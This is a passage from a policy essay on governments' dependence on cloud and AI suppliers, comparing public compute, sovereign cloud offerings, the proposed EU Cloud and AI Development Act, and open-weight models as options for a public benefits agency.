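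DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) calls this risk "compounded dependence", in which many organisations rely on the same few components, often obscure ones, without knowing that they share them. An agency can contract with two software companies as a precaution and later discover that both run on the same cloud. Commuri's *The state as tenant* (2026) describes governments' exposure to cloud failure as almost entirely uninsured, so the losses fall mostly on the public bodies and the people they serve.

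Owen Sayers, a security consultant who has worked on British policing systems, told Computer Weekly that the older, separate systems were less efficient but had no single point of critical failure. Government ownership does not guarantee such resilience. In September 2025 a battery fire at a state-run data centre in the South Korean city of Daejeon shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed a shared drive of civil servants' files that had no backup. South Korea has almost no public services on American clouds. The danger came from keeping too much in one building without a copy elsewhere, which a large cloud provider may be better equipped to avoid than a ministry.

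### Influence over policy

Dependence may also give companies influence over the rules that governments write. *Infrastructural Capture*, a paper from the Vienna research institute oiip, argues that large technology firms turn their role in running the American state into political leverage. They fund research and pay for fellows who help draft legislation, and their former employees are appointed to government posts. Each round of policy can then make the state more dependent on them.

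Documenting these channels is easier than showing that they changed a decision. AWS, for instance, helped pay for the RUSI paper that plays down the CLOUD Act and tells governments to accept that some dependence is inevitable. RUSI discloses the support and states that the research was independent. The paper's conclusions may well be right, but readers should know that AWS has a direct interest in them.

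A shortage of expertise in government could matter as much as lobbying. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found that 15 people manage the British government's relations with its largest digital suppliers, in a commercial network of about 6,000 civil servants. Officials this stretched have to rely on the company selling a product for much of what they know about it.

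There is also evidence that governments that depend on a company do not necessarily obey it. The British public sector relies heavily on Microsoft, but the CMA still proposed to designate the company.

### The state's power over its suppliers

The American government has gone further than regulation. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to the security of what the military buys.

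Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

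Much like European governments, the Pentagon worries that a supplier keeps some control over a system after the state has come to rely on it. But the Pentagon could choose among several American developers and punish one of them under American law. Even so, federal agencies did not act together, as GSA was still listing its discount on Claude in late November.

Few other governments have comparable power over an American AI company. Most have only the power that their contracts and their own regulators give them. In Britain, politicians have urged the prime minister to use a break clause to end the National Health Service's contract with Palantir, an American data analytics firm, but the health service would still need a replacement for Palantir's software.

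## Public compute, sovereign cloud and sovereign AI as responses

A government's right to leave a supplier is of little use without an alternative. Some governments try to create one by building or funding computing capacity, a policy known as public compute. Others buy sovereign cloud services, which are designed to keep data, operations or legal control within a chosen jurisdiction. Sovereign AI is a looser term for a state's efforts to control some or all of the AI stack it relies on.

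To compare these policies, suppose the benefits agency is in the European Union and its foreign suppliers have to stop serving it. Any layer it rents from them stops working at once. Chips it has bought keep working, but it cannot replace them when they fail. Foreign software on its own machines also keeps working, but becomes less secure without the supplier's updates. A layer that Europeans own and can maintain is unaffected.

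### Public compute

In January 2023 a government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a scheme to give academics access to compute. Kak and West, in *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, object that $2.25 billion of this was for six-year contracts with cloud providers, which would subsidise an already concentrated market. They see CloudBank, a government portal where researchers choose between AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and IBM, as a model for the scheme.

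The plan limited each provider to $200 million. If that limit covers the whole programme, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could receive at most $600 million between them, or 27% of the contract money. Smaller commercial clouds would gain, but researchers would still rent computing power from commercial providers.

John Etchemendy of Stanford University, who helped draft the proposal, defended renting by arguing that a public supercomputer would be obsolete within a few years. Hardware ages quickly, but cloud companies also have to replace theirs and recover the cost from their customers. New York State decided to build instead, and its Empire AI project combines $275 million of state money with $125 million from private donors to give a group of universities their own computing centre.

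In March 2024 NAIRR was still a pilot, and some companies reserved their donated resources for certain institutions or kinds of work. Congress still had to approve and fund the full version, and the bill to create it left open whether researchers would get cloud contracts, credits or something else. Kak and West were therefore criticising one possible design, and their objection would not apply to one built around government supercomputers.

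Public programmes are also small next to private ones. Amazon had pledged $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone. At their 2026 rate, the three hyperscalers take in $2.6 billion from cloud customers in less than two and a half days. India's public AI facility, AIRAWAT, was too small to meet demand from start-ups, and the government has since expanded its plans. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a count of government-backed AI projects by the American think tank CNAS, lists four new Indian infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI computing clusters.

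The EU funds public supercomputers and "AI factories" that give researchers and companies access to compute. It also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, enough to train leading models. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the estimated cost at €20 billion of public and private money. Amazon has pledged more than that for one American state.

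A public computing centre can end a government's dependence on foreign data centres, and on foreign cloud software if the centre's staff can run open-source replacements, but it still needs chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

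Most of these machines would be little use to the benefits agency. Supercomputers usually put jobs in a queue, which suits a researcher training a model overnight but not a claimant waiting for an answer. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, comes closer to what an agency needs, with a "EuroCloud Federation" through which public bodies would share data-centre and cloud capacity. A tax office with idle servers outside the filing season could lend them to the benefits agency and charge only for the extra cost. Private companies could not take part directly. But the scheme depends on public bodies having machines to share, and rich countries have moved away from running their own servers partly because the staff are expensive.

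### Sovereign cloud

Gaia-X, an association founded in 2020, was Europe's best-known attempt to create an alternative to the hyperscalers. Francesco Bonfiglio, its former chief executive, told the AI Now Institute that the members never agreed on its purpose. Some wanted a European hyperscaler, some wanted Gaia-X to lobby for restrictions on American firms, and others wanted it to write compulsory standards. Bonfiglio wanted a federation in which many small providers would follow common rules, so that customers could combine their services.

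As an association, Gaia-X could not make its standards mandatory. Competition rules also required it to admit foreign companies, and Microsoft and Amazon joined. Bonfiglio still defends admitting them. He thinks the mistake was letting lobbyists inside and outside the association weaken its requirements. If he started again, he would create a think tank to set the standards and a separate company to sell services.

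Bonfiglio has an obvious interest in blaming lobbyists, but his point about the confused purpose is more convincing because it reflects badly on the association he ran. The market figures he cites are weak evidence about Gaia-X because they show European providers losing share between 2017 and 2020, mostly before the project could have had any effect. The Commission's figures differ, showing a fall from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and no change since. On either set of figures, Gaia-X did not restore the market share that European providers had lost.

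Public buyers can now choose from a range of services sold as sovereign. In the weakest version, a hyperscaler owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. Amazon goes further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from its global network and has only EU-resident staff. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives less protection from American legal demands than a cloud run by a European partner.

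S3NS is a partner-run cloud. The French defence and technology group Thales owns most of it, and it runs on Google's cloud software. Customers are better protected from American demands for data because a European company controls the operation, but they still depend on Google for the software. If the US government barred Google from supporting S3NS, the service could probably continue for a while, but someone else would have to fix security flaws and develop new features.

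In April 2026 the European Commission awarded sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, and the winning bids included S3NS, the Google–Thales venture. Two months later, in its proposed Act, it dismissed the special versions that cloud providers had launched in response to sovereignty concerns, saying they left services open to foreign laws and to disruption. The award is compatible with that criticism if French control of S3NS removes the exposure to foreign laws, but the risk of disruption remains as long as the software comes from Google.

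The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the requirements, and the Commission's text sets out who checks compliance.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An independent auditor |
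| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | An independent auditor |

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Each member state would have a year to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as defence, justice and critical services, and to decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. An agency whose cloud doesn't meet the required level would then have up to 12 months to move. That is a short time for an agency whose programs depend on one supplier's database, although EU rules on switching should reduce the cost.

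The exceptions could matter as much as the levels. A public body could buy an unapproved service if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Eubelius, notes that the proposal does not define that phrase. An agency that has spent ten years building on Azure would have the strongest case for an exemption, so the rule might do least for the agencies that are most locked in.

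Level 3 has its own exception, under which the Commission could admit providers from a foreign country if that country's safeguards rule out unauthorised access to data and disruption of services. Eurosmart (2026), a digital security industry group, wants to close level 3 to companies under foreign control. This would be easier for buyers to understand but would give agencies fewer suppliers to choose from. Under the Commission's version, agencies' protection would depend on another government keeping its promises.

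The Act also covers AI models much less than its name suggests. Its definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. The benefits agency could therefore meet the rules by running a closed American model on an approved European cloud, if the developer agreed to supply it. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would award points for European technology, but the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120.

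None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both agree, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described the act as a proposal in August.

### Sovereign AI

CNAS counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes to give people access to compute, made up 80% of the projects launched in the first half of 2026. The count does not measure how much independence governments have gained. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project, and some projects are not yet running. Only a handful of places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes for compute, models and data.

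Much of the "sovereign" cloud and AI that governments buy comes from the companies they want to rely on less. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main sovereignty offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and concluded that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". Nvidia has led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries. A country that buys one may rely less on an American cloud but is then tied to Nvidia's chips and software.

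OpenAI offers governments local data centres and versions of its models adapted to their languages, but customers cannot inspect or retrain the underlying models. It has also shelved its Stargate data-centre project in the UK, which shows how far a national plan can depend on one company's priorities. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-aligned company G42 owns the physical infrastructure in its partnership with Microsoft, but Microsoft controls operations, so a government can own a data centre and still depend on a foreign company to run it.

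The Stanford researchers studied public descriptions of these products, not whether customers later found it harder to leave. They also credit the products with benefits, including keeping records in the country and giving some local developers their first access to advanced chips.

Since the AI Now Institute cited Mistral's Microsoft deal as evidence of dependence, Mistral has announced partnerships with ASML and the German business software company SAP. These give it more European support, but neither company supplies the AI chips it needs, and the partnerships do not show that it can reach customers without American platforms. For a public agency, how Mistral delivers its models matters more than who its partners are. In an interview quoted by AI Now in 2024, one of its founders said that it also installs its platform with customers who want full control. An agency that buys it this way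 would keep a working system even if Mistral's relationship with Microsoft changed.

Open-weight models give agencies a similar protection without a special contract. In February 2026, Tanner and colleagues cited an estimate that open models trailed closed ones by 15 months on average, and they thought the gap might shrink. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate the gap for the best open-weight models. The leader, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A government that rules out Chinese models could use Ergo and be roughly three months further behind, which is unlikely to matter for most questions about housing payments.

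The hardware is a bigger obstacle for a small public body. The earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so the model needs at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the text it is processing. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on one of these chips. A national agency could afford the larger system, but a town council would probably have to share one or use the smaller model.

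CNAS found that most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and that three-fifths of those models are American. A government agency that runs a downloaded model depends less on the developer than one that rents a model from an American company, because the developer cannot switch off the downloaded copy or read the agency's questions. But if the developer stops releasing new versions, the agency has to adapt and test a replacement or fall behind. An agency that uses a Chinese model also has to check how the model handles politically sensitive subjects and whether the code it writes is safe.

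Some countries reduce their dependence further by training their own models from scratch. Such projects make up about 40% of the model projects CNAS tracks, and all of their models are far behind the leading ones. They can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

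The table below shows what would happen to the benefits agency's assistant if foreign suppliers withdrew. "Ages" means the layer keeps working but gets no new parts or versions.

| Arrangement | Chips | Data centre | Cloud software | Model | Exposure to US data demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model on a hyperscaler's sovereign cloud | May stop | May stop | May stop | Stops | Remains |
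| Open-weight model on a partner-run cloud such as S3NS | Ages | Unaffected | Ages | Ages | Reduced |
| Open-weight model on a European-owned cloud | Ages | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Ages | Low |
| Open-weight model in a public data centre with open-source software | Ages | Unaffected | Unaffected | Ages | Low |

European ownership makes the most difference to the data centre, the cloud software and legal control. None of the arrangements gives Europe its own supply of advanced AI chips. Losing the supply of new chips would affect an agency more slowly, because it could keep using the chips it had while it looked for others.

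### Build, diversify or spend less

Supporters of the EuroStack campaign want Europe to build much more of the digital infrastructure it uses. Francesca Bria would start with digital identity, a digital euro and systems for exchanging data, which every public service could share. In *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure*, Warso (2024) makes a related case for publicly owned infrastructure that is open to everyone. She argues that regulation alone cannot change a market in which the public has no alternative of its own.

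EuroStack's proponents have called for about €300 billion over ten years, or €30 billion a year, which is a thousand times the yearly value of the Commission's sovereign cloud contracts. The difference helps explain why those contracts cannot create a European hyperscaler, but it also shows how much money governments would have to raise.

Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), think almost no country can control the full stack. They warn that trying could leave governments with expensive systems that few people use. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies at each layer, fixes those it can, spreads the rest among several suppliers and partners, and insists on common standards so that it can switch suppliers.

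Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions, as the report discloses, and TSMC also funds Brookings. The report states that donors did not influence its findings. Its conclusion favours continued trade with those donors, but its argument about chips is sound regardless of who funded it, because even the United States relies on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

EuroStack and managed interdependence have more in common than they appear to. EuroStack's backers are asking for shared infrastructure, not a complete European stack, so their plan does not fail just because self-sufficiency is impossible. Managed interdependence has a weakness too, because a government that splits its work between AWS and Azure is still exposed to American law and sanctions. It needs at least one capable supplier outside the United States, and the market has not produced one of comparable size.

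The main disagreement is whether such a supplier would be worth its cost. A credible European cloud could help even agencies that never use it, because their current suppliers would have to charge less to keep them. That benefit disappears if the European service is so much worse that nobody would switch to it. The case for building one therefore depends largely on Bonfiglio's claim that most public bodies do not need a hyperscaler's scale. Governments could test that claim by moving ordinary services first.

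The AI Now Institute asks whether large-scale AI is worth funding at all. It considers sovereignty and competitiveness poorly defined goals, and wants governments to show that AI will raise productivity or improve public services before they pay for more of it. An assistant that gives wrong answers would be no better for claimants if it were European-owned instead of American. The institute also worries about data centres' energy use and about agencies replacing staff with systems they cannot do without.

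AI models have improved a lot since AI Now raised these doubts in 2024, which strengthens the case that they can do useful work for public agencies. But this doesn't mean every government should pay to train one, especially when it can download a model only a few months behind the best. AI Now's doubts are a much weaker argument against spending on ordinary cloud services, because a tax office needs somewhere safe to keep its records whether or not it uses AI.
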